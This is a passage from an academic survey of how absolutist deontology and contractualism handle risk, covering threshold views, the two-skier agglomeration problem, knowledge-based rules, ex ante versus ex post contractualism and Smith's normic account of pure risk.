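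Suppose his threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent. Since 8 is less than 10, he may shoot each skier, considered separately. On his theory he also ought to, since shooting each one will very probably stop a murderer and save ten people. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that both skiers are murderers is 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6 per cent. Shooting both therefore carries a 15.4 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is above the threshold, so he must not shoot both.

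If each of two independent acts has a probability *p* of violating a constraint, the probability that at least one of them does is 2*p* − *p*². For small risks this is almost double *p*, so two risks that are each just below the threshold will together exceed it. The problem arises only if the risks are at least partly separate. If the skiers were partners, so that either both were murderers or neither was, the chance of killing an innocent person would be 8 per cent however many he shot.

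Huemer thinks the threshold view conflicts here with a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If each of two actions is appropriate whether or not you do the other, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like that of Susan, who works for a bomb squad. Cutting either the red wire or the blue wire will defuse a bomb, but cutting both will set it off, so she may cut one wire only if she leaves the other alone. The skiers are different because shooting one of them has no effect on whether the other is a murderer, or on the avalanche he is about to start.

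One reply is that the man should consider each shot separately. Each is permissible, so he may fire both, and the 15.4 per cent risk doesn't matter because no single act carries it. Jackson and Smith answer with a case in which the man can kill both skiers with one bullet. Firing it is a single act with a 15.4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold forbids it. But it is hard to believe that he may kill the two skiers with two bullets and not with one.

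Tarsney proposes counting choices rather than movements. He imagines someone who must press one of four buttons. The red button sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, the green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation and gives it to charity, the yellow one does both, and the blue one does neither. Someone who presses the yellow button makes one movement but settles two moral questions. In the same way, a man who kills both skiers with one bullet has made two choices, and each passes the test.

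Tarsney thinks deontologists already have a reason to judge each choice separately, because they forbid telling one lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later.

But this doesn't help if the man has to kill both skiers with one bullet or leave both alone. Shooting is then a single choice with a 15.4 per cent risk, so he must let all twenty people die. If he had also been able to shoot the skiers separately, he would have been allowed to kill both with the one bullet and save everyone. His duty to the twenty people would then depend on an option he was never going to use. Tarsney grants that this is extremely counterintuitive.

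In his view, though, every absolutist has to accept something about as odd. Suppose one person may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then presumably a thousand people, in different places, may each do the same for different groups of ten, though it is 99.996 per cent certain that at least one innocent person will die. If so, it seems that one person may run all thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once, with a thousand buttons or with one master button that triggers them all. It would be strange if he could not press the master button just because the separate buttons had broken, or because he had learned that exactly ten of the targets were innocent, or because he had learned their names. But by then he is knowingly killing ten particular innocent people to save 10,000 others, which an absolutist says he must never do.

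An absolutist has to stop this argument at some step. Tarsney would stop it when the separate buttons break and a thousand choices become one, the same answer he gives about the single bullet. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) proposes a threshold that applies to each potential victim's own risk, which would stop the argument only at the last step, when the names are revealed. Both positions are uncomfortable, but they are better than stopping at the first step, which would forbid a 1 per cent risk even to save ten lives.

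### Applying the threshold to a series of acts

The absolutist could instead apply the threshold to series of acts as well as to single ones. The man may then shoot either skier, but once he has shot one, he must spare the other because a second shot would take the total risk above 10 per cent. This respects Huemer's principle, since whether each shot is permissible now depends on whether he fires the other. It also makes the number of bullets irrelevant. Ten people die in the second avalanche, but absolutists already accept consequences of that kind.

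The solution looks much worse when the series is long. Huemer imagines courts that convict people only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, this means a chance of less than one in 100,000, a stricter standard than any real court could meet. If the chance is one in 100,000 in every case and the courts convict a million people, they will punish about ten innocent people, and the probability that everyone they convict is guilty is about one in 22,000.

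If the limit applies to the whole series, the courts would have to stop after about a thousand convictions, when the chance that they had punished an innocent person reached 1 per cent. They could convict a million people within the limit only if each convict had about a one in 100 million chance of being innocent. Evidence is hardly ever that good, because witnesses may lie and laboratories may mix up samples. Huemer concludes that this version of absolutism would prohibit almost any system of criminal justice in a large society, unless the threshold were absurdly high.

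It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If everyone's do, each conviction uses up some of the whole country's permitted risk, and the standard of proof has to rise towards certainty as juries convict more people. A defendant tried late in the year might then go free on evidence that would have convicted him in January.

If only a person's own acts count towards the threshold, different juries need different standards of proof. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent. A new jury could convict when it was 95 per cent sure of the defendant's guilt, but a jury that had already convicted somebody with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent would need to be about 99 per cent sure. Two members of the same jury might need different standards because one had sat on a jury before. Tarsney describes this as giving everyone a lifetime budget of moral risk, and finds it implausible that one person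 may take a risk that another may not, just because the other has used more of her budget.

Suppose a judge learns that a man she sentenced years ago was innocent. Any series of acts that includes his sentence is now certain to have punished an innocent person, so if his sentence still counts, she may never sentence anybody again. Counting only future acts would be more sensible. But then the man with the rifle may shoot both skiers if he considers each shot separately, and may not if he plans both in advance. A company that releases one AI system after another would likewise have to decide which of its own and its competitors' releases to count together.

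Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* shows that the same difficulty arises for any theory that puts a fixed limit on how risky an act may be, whether it measures risk by the probability of a violation, the expected amount of wrongdoing or something more complicated. Such a theory should give a verdict on every act, forbid some acts that aren't certain to violate a constraint, permit some acts that might, and treat morally equivalent acts alike, but it can't do all four. The proof relies on the way permissible risks accumulate. If a society may each week run a 0.1 per cent risk of causing a child to be tortured, and its threshold is 1 per cent, the total risk passes the threshold in the eleventh week, and eleven permissible acts together carry the same risk as a single forbidden one.

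He mentions two ways out for defenders of fixed limits. They could say that there is only one correct way to divide what a person does into acts, which is close to Tarsney's view about choices. Or they could say that a series has moral features of its own and is never equivalent to a single act. (Lee-Stronach thinks that absolutism can also survive in other forms, including some that judge an act partly by comparing it with the alternatives.)

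### One death and a million

A threshold of the kind discussed so far limits the probability of killing anybody at all, regardless of how many people might die. In an example from MacAskill and Mogensen, someone is about to press a button that will bring him a modest benefit. He believes that it might also kill one person, but the probability is very slightly below the threshold at which he has to care. Then he learns that the button might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. Clearly he should think again, but the threshold gives him no reason to, because the probability hasn't changed.

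The case is meant as an objection to Lenman's idea of disregarding unforeseeable effects. An absolutist who accepts a probability threshold doesn't have to disregard risks below it, because they still count against an act. He can say that a modest benefit might justify a tiny chance of one death but not the same chance of a million deaths.

A variant of the case causes trouble for the absolutist, however. Suppose there are two ways of stopping an epidemic that would kill a billion people. One has a 1.1 per cent chance of killing a single bystander, and the other has a 0.9 per cent chance of killing a million. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the absolutist must rule out the first but may choose the second, even though the expected death toll is about a hundredth of one death for the first and 9,000 for the second. It is hard to see how respect for people's right not to be killed could favour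 the second method.

The natural repair is to lower the threshold as the number of potential victims rises. If the threshold is 1 per cent for one death, it could be one in 100 million for a million deaths. For risks like these, that limits the expected number of killings to 0.01. This rule forbids the second method by a wide margin, but it also forbids much else. A vaccine that kills one recipient in ten million would kill about ten people if 100 million received it. That is a thousand times the limit, so the rule would forbid the vaccine even if the epidemic would otherwise kill ten million. The courts would still reach the limit after a thousand convictions, and Lee-Stronach's result applies to this limit too.

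A rule might lower the threshold more slowly, for example to one in 100,000 for a million deaths. But the absolutist would then have to defend a curve instead of one number. Tarsney sees a similar reason to adjust the threshold when constraints differ in seriousness. He thinks deontologists who fully adjust for seriousness will end up multiplying probabilities by degrees of wrongness and lose much of what made their theory distinctive.

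### Knowledge in place of a number

Some philosophers think we shouldn't look for a numerical threshold. According to Tarsney, Yoaav Isaacs suggests in "Duty and Knowledge" (2014) that a person may take a morally risky option only if he knows that it won't be an act of the forbidden kind. Tarsney counts "Moral absolutism defended" (2008), a reply to Jackson and Smith by Hawley, another defender of absolutism, as a defence of the threshold view.

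Tenenbaum develops a version based on knowledge in more detail. In one of his examples, a person may kill a culpable aggressor in self-defence, but all other killing is absolutely forbidden. The permission applies only if the shooter knows that the target is a culpable aggressor.

If we extend this rule to the defence of others, it can handle the case of the two skiers. With an 8 per cent chance that each is innocent, the man presumably doesn't know that either is a murderer, so he may not shoot one or both of them, however many bullets he uses. If he has overheard them planning the avalanches on the radio, he knows that both are murderers and may shoot both. Because the rule doesn't depend on probabilities, the two risks can't add up to a forbidden total. But in the original case, he must let twenty people die even though each skier is 92 per cent likely to be a murderer. Anyone who found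 it obvious that he should shoot at least one of them will think the rule too strict.

The rule also explains when people have to find out more before they act. If a dinner guest is vegetarian, it isn't enough for her host to reason that she probably eats meat because she grew up in Texas. He has to ask her. Once she has told him, questioning her friends would be a waste of time. A person who isn't sure whether the man standing next to a terrorist is a bodyguard or a passer-by also needs to check before shooting. A probability threshold could require him to check too, but someone would have to specify what probability he needed to reach.

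Tenenbaum disagrees with Isaacs about the role of knowledge in duties. A duty to cook a vegetarian meal if you *know* that your guest is vegetarian would let a meat lover avoid phoning her so that he wouldn't find out. Tenenbaum therefore keeps knowledge out of the content of the duty, which is to give vegetarian guests vegetarian food. Knowledge matters because it affects what a person can do intentionally. A man who has forgotten what he promised his wife he would do can't intentionally keep the promise. He can buy yogurt in the hope that it was what he promised, but that is a different act. The disagreement matters less for killing, because a rule that forbids shooting unless you know the target is guilty gives nobody a reason to stay ignorant.

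Tenenbaum thinks that people usually know enough to go about an ordinary day, and that he is normally in a position to know that he isn't killing anyone. This seems right for making breakfast, but it is less clear for a driver who has one chance in ten million of killing a pedestrian. Many philosophers deny that someone with a lottery ticket knows it will lose, even at those odds. If the driver likewise doesn't know that he won't kill anyone, the view forbids him to drive, and it would again be close to Zero Risk Tolerance.

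Tenenbaum avoids this by having separate rules for risks. One might forbid endangering a life except to secure a very significant good, and another might permit imposing trivial risks for small goods. The first rule would permit a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, and the second would permit taking a child with a severe nut allergy to a public place. Neither would permit a parent to dangle a baby from the top of a tower block to give it some fresh air. He thinks endangering a life and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and that the difference need not be one of probability. He says he is a poor driver and a terrible shot, so a passenger in his car may be more likely to die than a person he fires at from ten metres away, but he endangers only the person he fires at.

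These rules match common opinion well, but they still need a threshold. If enough good can justify endangering someone, an absolutist needs some boundary, even a vague one, above which imposing a risk counts as killing and no good can justify it. Tarsney makes a related point about Isaacs, that if nobody can know something unless it is sufficiently probable, a rule about knowledge closely resembles a probability threshold. The knowledge rule is still an improvement in one respect, since everyone needs to distinguish knowing from not knowing, and the absolutist hasn't invented the distinction to save his theory.

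Knowledge might also help with the button, because what a person knows may depend on what is at stake. Tenenbaum imagines charging children $20 to pet his llama, Larry. One girl hates it when llamas spit on her, but he knows that Larry doesn't spit, so he may take her money. Then he hears that she has a severe allergy to llama saliva, which would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He should now turn her away, and Tenenbaum suggests that he no longer knows that Larry won't spit. If that is right, someone could know that a button was harmless when one life was at stake but not know it when a million lives were.

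This is convenient for the absolutist, but it is odd that news about a girl's allergy would change what anyone knows about a llama. A simpler explanation is that his knowledge stayed the same and the small chance of being wrong became more important. That explanation again requires weighing probabilities against harms. Tenenbaum doesn't claim to have settled the issue, which philosophers dispute for reasons unrelated to absolute rights.

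The problem of the two skiers also doesn't go away entirely. Suppose a soldier fires only at people he knows to be culpable aggressors, but he also knows that soldiers make mistakes and that in a long enough war he will probably kill an innocent person. He may fire each shot, considered separately. But if he considers the whole war before it starts, he doesn't know that he will kill only aggressors, so the absolute prohibition applies and he shouldn't go. Whether he may go to war would then seem to depend on how far ahead he thinks, which Tenenbaum agrees would be absurd. Legislators who set up a court system are in a similar position, because they know that some jury will punish an innocent person, even though no jury will do so knowingly.

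Tenenbaum answers that a series of acts is sometimes itself an act with its own moral status. Going to war is a different kind of act from firing a shot, and so is setting up a court system from holding a trial. In his view, firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is no different from imposing the same total risk all at once. He also describes a man who brings his dog to an office where one colleague, he doesn't know which, is dangerously allergic to dogs. She would suffer only if she got stuck in a lift with the dog, which is so unlikely that it is permissible for him to bring it. If he then takes a job operating the lift, each trip is as safe as before, but the risk becomes serious over months of trips, and he ought to leave the dog at home.

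Tenenbaum therefore accepts that a person can do something wrong through a series of acts that are each permissible, and he considers this an advantage of his theory. This is plausible for long series. Any one cigarette does a smoker almost no harm, whether or not he smokes the others, but smoking all of them is a bad idea. Huemer's principle is much harder to reject when there are only two acts, as with the skiers, and the rule about knowledge happens to avoid a conflict there.

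The theory lacks a general way to tell which series of acts count as acts in their own right. Without one, the soldier can't tell whether he is fighting a war, which might be permissible even though an innocent person will probably die, or just firing many shots.

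## Should risk be measured for each person or for everyone together?

In the two-skier case, each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent. The 15.4 per cent risk that made it wrong to shoot both is the chance that at least one of them is innocent, so neither skier faces that risk himself. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the problem disappears if the constraint on killing rests on what each person is entitled to object to. A skier can object that there is an 8 per cent chance he has done nothing wrong. His objection doesn't get stronger because another skier is in the same position, and the two skiers have no rights as a pair beyond those each of them has.

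On this view, the threshold limits the risk to each holder of the right. In Huemer's more exact version, an act is absolutely forbidden if its probability of violating a particular individual's rights is greater than *t*. Otherwise, good enough consequences may justify it. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the man may shoot either skier or both, and it doesn't matter whether he uses two bullets or one.

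A threshold for each person also makes criminal courts possible. Suppose again that the threshold is 1 per cent and each convict has one chance in 100,000 of being innocent. A country can then convict a million people, since none of them faces more than a thousandth of the permitted risk, and no jury has to know what other juries have decided. This is a large improvement on a threshold for the whole series of trials. It also fits the ordinary idea of a right, which belongs to one person and gives that person grounds for complaint.

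### Several risks to the same person

Huemer points out that the agglomeration problem returns when the risks fall on one person. If two independent acts each have an 8 per cent chance of violating the same man's rights, his total risk is 15.4 per cent, so each act passes the test but doing both fails it. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer than those with different victims and may seem less troubling.

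They are not that rare, though. Some burglars come before the courts repeatedly. If each conviction has a 0.05 per cent chance of being wrong, a burglar's risk of having suffered at least one wrongful punishment passes 1 per cent with his twenty-first conviction, so the court would have to acquit him on evidence that would convict a first offender. And a danger to everybody at once is also a danger to each person, so measuring it person by person makes it no smaller. If a company released a new AI system every year, each with an independent 0.3 per cent chance of killing everyone, the fourth release would push every living person's total risk past a limit of 1 per cent.

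An absolutist could reply that each agent has a separate risk budget for each potential victim. This is less strange than the single lifetime budget that Tarsney rejects, because someone who has endangered a neighbour several times probably should take more care with that neighbour than with other people. But separate budgets don't help with the burglar case.

### Three ways to end a war

Huemer's other objection is more damaging. In his example, Joe is a soldier in a just war, where killing innocent non-combatants violates their rights but killing enemy combatants does not. The threshold is 10 per cent. Joe can choose among three tactics, each of which would end the war and save many times more lives than it took.

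He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, which would frighten the leader into surrendering. There is a 10.1 per cent chance that the brother is an innocent non-combatant. He could bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10 per cent chance that they are all innocent and a 90 per cent chance that they are all combatants. Or he could program a computer to pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants.

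| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Chance of killing at least one innocent person | Expected number of innocent people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Almost anyone would say that shooting the brother is the least bad of these and destroying a city is by far the worst. Yet the per-person rule forbids only the shooting. The bomb and the missile don't expose anyone to more than a 10 per cent risk of being killed, so the lives they save can justify them. If Joe had to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city, the rule would require him to destroy the city.

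An overall threshold of 10 per cent also gives the wrong answer about the brother and the building, but at least it forbids the missile, which is certain to kill innocent people. Lowering the per-person threshold doesn't solve the problem. If an act exposes *N* people to the same risk, a limit of *t* for each person permits up to *t* × *N* expected killings. In a world of eight billion people, a limit of one in a million would permit an act that was certain to kill 8,000 people chosen by lottery.

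A defender of the rule might say that Joe is aiming at innocent people when he launches the missile, and only leaves it to the computer to decide which ones, whereas a court aims to punish the guilty and sometimes makes a mistake. The absolutist could therefore add a separate ban on aiming at people one knows to be innocent, whoever they turn out to be. This ban seems to give the right answer about the missile, but it doesn't cover side effects. Suppose a factory in a country of 100 million people is certain to poison 900,000 of them, and nobody can tell which. Each person's risk is 0.9 per cent, so a rule with a limit of 1 per cent would allow the factory. The absolutist could object only by arguing that the factory's benefits were too small, which is the kind of argument that absolute rights were supposed to make unnecessary.

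The rule also makes Joe's duty depend on what he happens to know. Suppose the computer displays the name of the chosen city a minute before the launch. The risk to its inhabitants rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, so he must stop the missile. If he had switched off the screen beforehand, he could have let it launch. It is hard to believe that the rights of a million people depend on whether a screen is on.

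### What can anyone say to the person who is harmed?

Contractualists have a similar dispute. Contractualism is the theory, due mainly to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), that an act is right if and only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists save Ann no matter how many people would be spared a headache, because they compare her complaint with each of the others separately and don't add the others together.

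Contractualists aren't normally absolutists, since somebody else's complaint against an equal or greater harm could override Ann's. But they also begin with what each individual can complain about, so they have to decide how much a complaint against a risk should count. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the act. A 1 per cent risk of death gives someone a complaint that is 1 per cent as strong as a complaint against certain death. Ex post contractualists look at how people will end up. If it is practically certain that somebody will die, that person has a full-strength complaint, whoever it turns out to be.

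Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), gives an example that separates the two views. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The third fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom the doctors have already identified from their genes.

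An ex post contractualist chooses the paralysing vaccine, because some children will die with either of the others, and dying is worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick chooses the gamble. Suppose that for Ann, now one of the children, a life in full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The paralysing vaccine is then worth 8 to her, and the gamble 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anybody who cared only about Ann would choose the gamble for her. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors can tell all the parents, including those whose children die, that they did what was best for each child on the evidence they had.

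The idea behind this is the ex ante Pareto principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people ought to choose one option over another if it is better for each person, given the uncertainty. The principle doesn't support the vaccine that fails the 1,000 identified children, because that vaccine is clearly not in their interest. Frick thinks it would be wrong to use it when the paralysing vaccine could save them.

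This is a powerful argument. Scanlon, who had been the leading ex post contractualist, changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's article for the change. Rüger also finds the argument seductive, but he thinks contractualists should reject it.

### Gridlock or addition

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, thinks neither view gives contractualists what they want. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015), she argues that if people may object ex post, somebody can veto almost anything useful. Suppose that building a new bridge will kill someone. If he could foresee his death, he would reject any principle that allowed the project, and his complaint would be stronger than that of any driver stuck in traffic. The philosopher John Broome called this moral gridlock. It closely resembles the paralysis problem, but it arises in a theory without absolute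 constraints.

If people may object to a policy only ex ante, each will favour the policy that gives them the best prospects. When the risks and benefits are spread evenly, that policy will also have the greatest expected total benefit. Contractualists would then be adding up harms and benefits after all.

Fried allows that the two methods give different answers when some people are known to face worse odds than others, and Frick's vaccines show how different. On the figures above, the gamble and the vaccine that fails the identified children are each worth an expected 9,990,000 units of welfare, and the paralysing vaccine only 8,000,000. Someone who adds up welfare will be indifferent between the first two and prefer either to the paralysing vaccine. Frick ranks the vaccine that fails the identified children last. So ex ante contractualism protects mostly those whose risk is known to be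 unusually high. Fried thinks people are rarely known to face such a risk of accidental injury.

In practice, she says, contractualists have often mixed the two views, counting harms that are certain to happen in full and discounting uncertain ones. Scanlon, for example, says that a broadcaster must rescue a worker who is in agony under live wires, even if this interrupts a World Cup match for hundreds of millions of viewers. But he would let it build new transmission towers to improve the picture if it takes reasonable precautions, even though some builders will probably suffer injuries just as bad.

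Fried doubts that certainty can matter so much, since no real act is certain to do harm. A harm can also look certain or uncertain depending on how someone describes the act. If a flu vaccine kills one recipient in a million, the same ten million injections can be described individually, as each very unlikely to kill, or together, as killing about ten people.

It also matters when we assess a person's interests. Kamm would let an ordinary ambulance speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. But she rejects an ambulance set in advance not to stop for pedestrians, because once someone is in its path, the arrangement is no longer in that person's interest. Fried replies that this is the same person whose chances the arrangement improved earlier. Anyone who thinks the later point of view should settle the matter needs to say why.

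Fried concludes that any workable rule for risky activities must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. An absolutist already accepts something like this for risks below his threshold, but he wants a limit on such trade-offs. The argument from Ann's prospects doesn't provide one, because a large enough benefit to Ann could make almost any risk short of certain death worth taking for her.

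### Victims nobody can name in advance

Ex post contractualists give more weight to victims whom nobody can identify beforehand than ex ante contractualists do. Fried discusses an example by Sophia Reibetanz, in which 100 labourers are working in a field with a hidden mine. A passer-by can disarm it, but will certainly catch pneumonia if he does. If he leaves it, one of the labourers is certain to suffer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Ex ante, each labourer's complaint is 1/100 × 10 = 0.1 and the passer-by's is 1, so he may leave the mine. Ex post, one labourer has a complaint of 10, so the passer-by must disarm it. Fried notes that even people who discount complaints by their probability find the ex ante answer unacceptable.

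Rüger has a case in which the ex ante view leads to a death. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and the rest of extra-heavy glass. He makes a bystander choose where he will shoot. A shot at the ordinary box will kill the hostage inside. If he shoots at the other 25, the glass will divert the bullets, but the debris will disfigure the hostages and lower their lifelong welfare from 10 to 9.5. (If the bystander refuses to choose, they all die.)

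If the villain can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds will spare her. In another version, the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage's expected welfare is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Ex ante contractualists therefore have to let the person in the ordinary box die to save 25 people from disfigurement. With fewer than 20 other hostages, they would have to spare that person by the same calculation. Rüger objects that this is the kind of counting contractualists set out to avoid, since adding hostages doesn't make anyone's injuries worse.

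He is right that it seems odd for a life to count for less because the glass is opaque. But a defender of the ex ante view can reply that all 26 hostages, if they cared only about themselves, would ask for the shot at the ordinary box. A bystander who refused to take it would be protecting one hostage from a choice that hostage would have made herself.

Bastian Steuwer tries to avoid both problems in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* by discounting complaints for objective risk, meaning real chance in the world, but not for ignorance. On this view, Zeta would presumably have a full complaint even in an opaque box, because she is already sitting in it. Rüger doubts that the physical world contains real chances, and he thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on their existence. Steuwer's proposal also wouldn't help with Joe's missile if the computer made a truly random choice,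 because before that choice each city would have a real 90 per cent chance of surviving.

Frick thinks the ex post view gives unidentified victims too much weight. In one case, a miner is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner. He faces certain death, which obviously matters more than the two percentage points of risk that any one of the others would avoid.

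According to Frick, ex post contractualists would let the trapped miner die, because two deaths are worse than one. Rüger answers that they needn't treat the two deaths as certain, since the chance of saving at least two lives is only about 60 per cent. He also thinks it is reasonable to add up these risks but not headaches, because nobody suffers the sum of a million headaches, whereas somebody may well be killed if the mine stays dangerous.

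The ex ante view looks worse as the numbers grow. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, but each miner can still complain about only two percentage points of risk. Frick admits that at some number his theory goes too far, and he would then let the total loss of life override it. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could make the same exception when their view leads to bad results, and he doubts that a theory with such exceptions is worth much. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks the ex ante view captures many intuitions about whether to save the greater number or those most at risk, but that it may be impossible to make it fit them all.

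### When everyone would die together

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that ex post contractualists should not put a high priority on preventing catastrophes, at least when they can reduce the risk only slightly, even though they give full weight to unidentified victims. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that is almost certain to save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund AI security research that would benefit a country of 100 million people. Each person in the country has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that chance. This would save 50 lives on average (100,000,000 × 0.0000005).

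If risk is measured ex ante, each of the 100 million has a complaint one two-millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death, while each patient's complaint is almost at full strength. Someone who never adds up complaints will choose the patients. Curran thinks that people who sometimes add them up should also choose the patients, because complaints this weak are irrelevant beside a patient's. She compares them to the complaint of a man who sees a child choking across the road. He must cross to help her, even if there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him.

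The ex post answer depends on whether the risks are independent. If each citizen ran a separate risk, Arthur could be confident that roughly 50 more people would die without the research, and their complaints would outweigh those of the ten patients. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million people or none of them, so there is no outcome in which the research saves 50. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints against death and discounts each by 99.99995 per cent, because the research makes only a 0.00005 per cent difference to the chance of those deaths. Together, the discounted complaints would still be worth 50 lives. But each is negligible when compared individually with a patient's complaint, so Arthur should treat the patients on this view too.

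It is strange for a danger to become easier to neglect because it would kill everyone together. Curran replies that an average matters only if it is a good guide to what will happen. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost certain that nobody will die for lack of the research. So if he chose the research instead, he couldn't tell the patients that he was letting them die to save 50 others. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects the most popular versions of both views and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people.

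Curran is discussing whom to help, and a deontologist would give extra weight to a complaint against someone who created the danger. Even so, someone who imposed a one-in-two-million risk of death on a whole country could use her method to argue that each citizen's complaint was extremely weak. The argument would not work for a larger risk. Curran stresses that these complaints are weak because Arthur can change the risk by only a tiny amount. If an AI policy added 5 percentage points to everyone's chance of being killed, each person's complaint would be 100,000 times as strong as a citizen's complaint in her example.

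## Is putting someone at risk itself a violation of their rights?

A man puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she sleeps on and never learns what happened. A limit on the risk of killing people can explain why he shouldn't have pulled the trigger, but not what he did to her, because he neither killed nor hurt her. Philosophers call this a pure risk, meaning a risk of harm that never comes about.

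Most people think he still wronged her. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) lists several signs that the man violated her rights and didn't merely behave badly. No amount of fun for him or his friends could justify what he did. A passer-by could have used even extreme force to stop him, and a court could punish him severely.

Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a research project outline, gives a reason to care whether she has a right against the risk. People may normally defend themselves because someone threatens their rights, and claim compensation because someone has violated them. If she had no right against the risk, it would be unclear what the passer-by was defending.

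Some philosophers think that being put at risk is itself a harm. Claire Finkelstein thinks it makes a person worse off, and John Oberdiek thinks it reduces her autonomy by narrowing her options. This is hard to believe about someone who slept through the danger and whose life went exactly as it would have without it. Even if risk is a harm, we still need to know which risks people have a right against.

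### Any risk, or only a high one?

Smith gives a counterexample to the simplest view, that people have a right against any risk of harm. A man making toast has a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour, but she has no right that he refrain. If a right against any risk were absolute, nobody could permissibly make toast or do much else, which is the paralysis problem again.

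The philosopher David McCarthy defends a right against all risks by denying that it is absolute. A man who will die without a certain drug may take some from another person's stockpile if there is no time to ask. In the usual terminology, he infringes the owner's right but doesn't violate it, because he has a good enough reason. On McCarthy's view, a right against risk is stronger when the harm would be worse or more likely, so a tiny risk is easy to justify. Smith objects that a right means little if someone's wish for toast can outweigh it.

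The alternative is a right against high risks only. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that anyone who believed in rights against risk would need this kind of threshold to avoid paralysis. She was sceptical of such rights, partly because the threshold would be vague and people would end up with far too many rights.

A threshold also gives the wrong answer about a safer form of roulette. Suppose the man puts his one bullet into one of two million six-chamber revolvers and picks a revolver at random. His neighbour's chance of dying is one in 12 million, lower than the one in ten million we assumed for a pedestrian when somebody drives to the shops. Any threshold that permits the drive therefore permits the game. But it still seems that he may not play it for fun, and that the passer-by may stop him.

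Dennis McKerlie raised another problem. If the threshold applies to each person separately, someone can avoid infringing any rights by spreading a risk over many people. In McCarthy's version of the case, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold is between those figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes anyone's right, although dumping it in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody. Joe's choice among three ways to end a war raised the same problem. McKerlie thought that only group rights could solve it, and they fit badly with a theory about what each individual can claim.

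Thomson and McCarthy both suggested that the difference between roulette and toast may lie in what the man intends, since the point of roulette is to put somebody in danger. Smith replies with two cases. In one, a man's toaster is broken and a friend will make him toast if he plays the two-million-revolver game on his neighbour. He only wants the toast, but this hardly improves what he does. In the other, a spiteful man who doesn't like toast makes some purely to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of fire. His motive is ugly, but she may not break his fingers or smash his toaster to stop him. The cases are convincing, and they suggest that the difference lies in the risks themselves.

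### Measuring risk by what would need explaining

Smith keeps the right against high risk but measures risk differently. On the normic account, the risk of a harm is greater the less abnormal that harm would be, and a harm is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If the man had shot his neighbour at roulette, the shooting would have needed no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and that one was as normal as any other. Likewise, any particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely improbable, but none needs more explanation than the rest.

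If a careful driver kills a pedestrian, by contrast, people want to know what went wrong, and there is usually an answer, such as failed brakes, black ice or a child who ran out from behind a van. Careful driving therefore carries a low normic risk, lower than that of roulette even when roulette is less likely to kill. Drunk driving carries a higher normic risk than careful driving because a crash would need little explanation beyond the driver's drinking.

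Smith makes this idea more exact by ranking possible worlds, complete ways things could have gone, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes it, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the agent performs the act. For roulette the abnormality is 0, however many revolvers there are, because the neighbour dies in some of the most normal worlds in which the man plays. For careful driving it might be 7. An act infringes a person's right if the abnormality of harm to that person is below some threshold.

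Smith still thinks that probability is a legitimate measure of risk, and that it can make the game with two million revolvers less bad than the ordinary game, though not as innocent as making toast.

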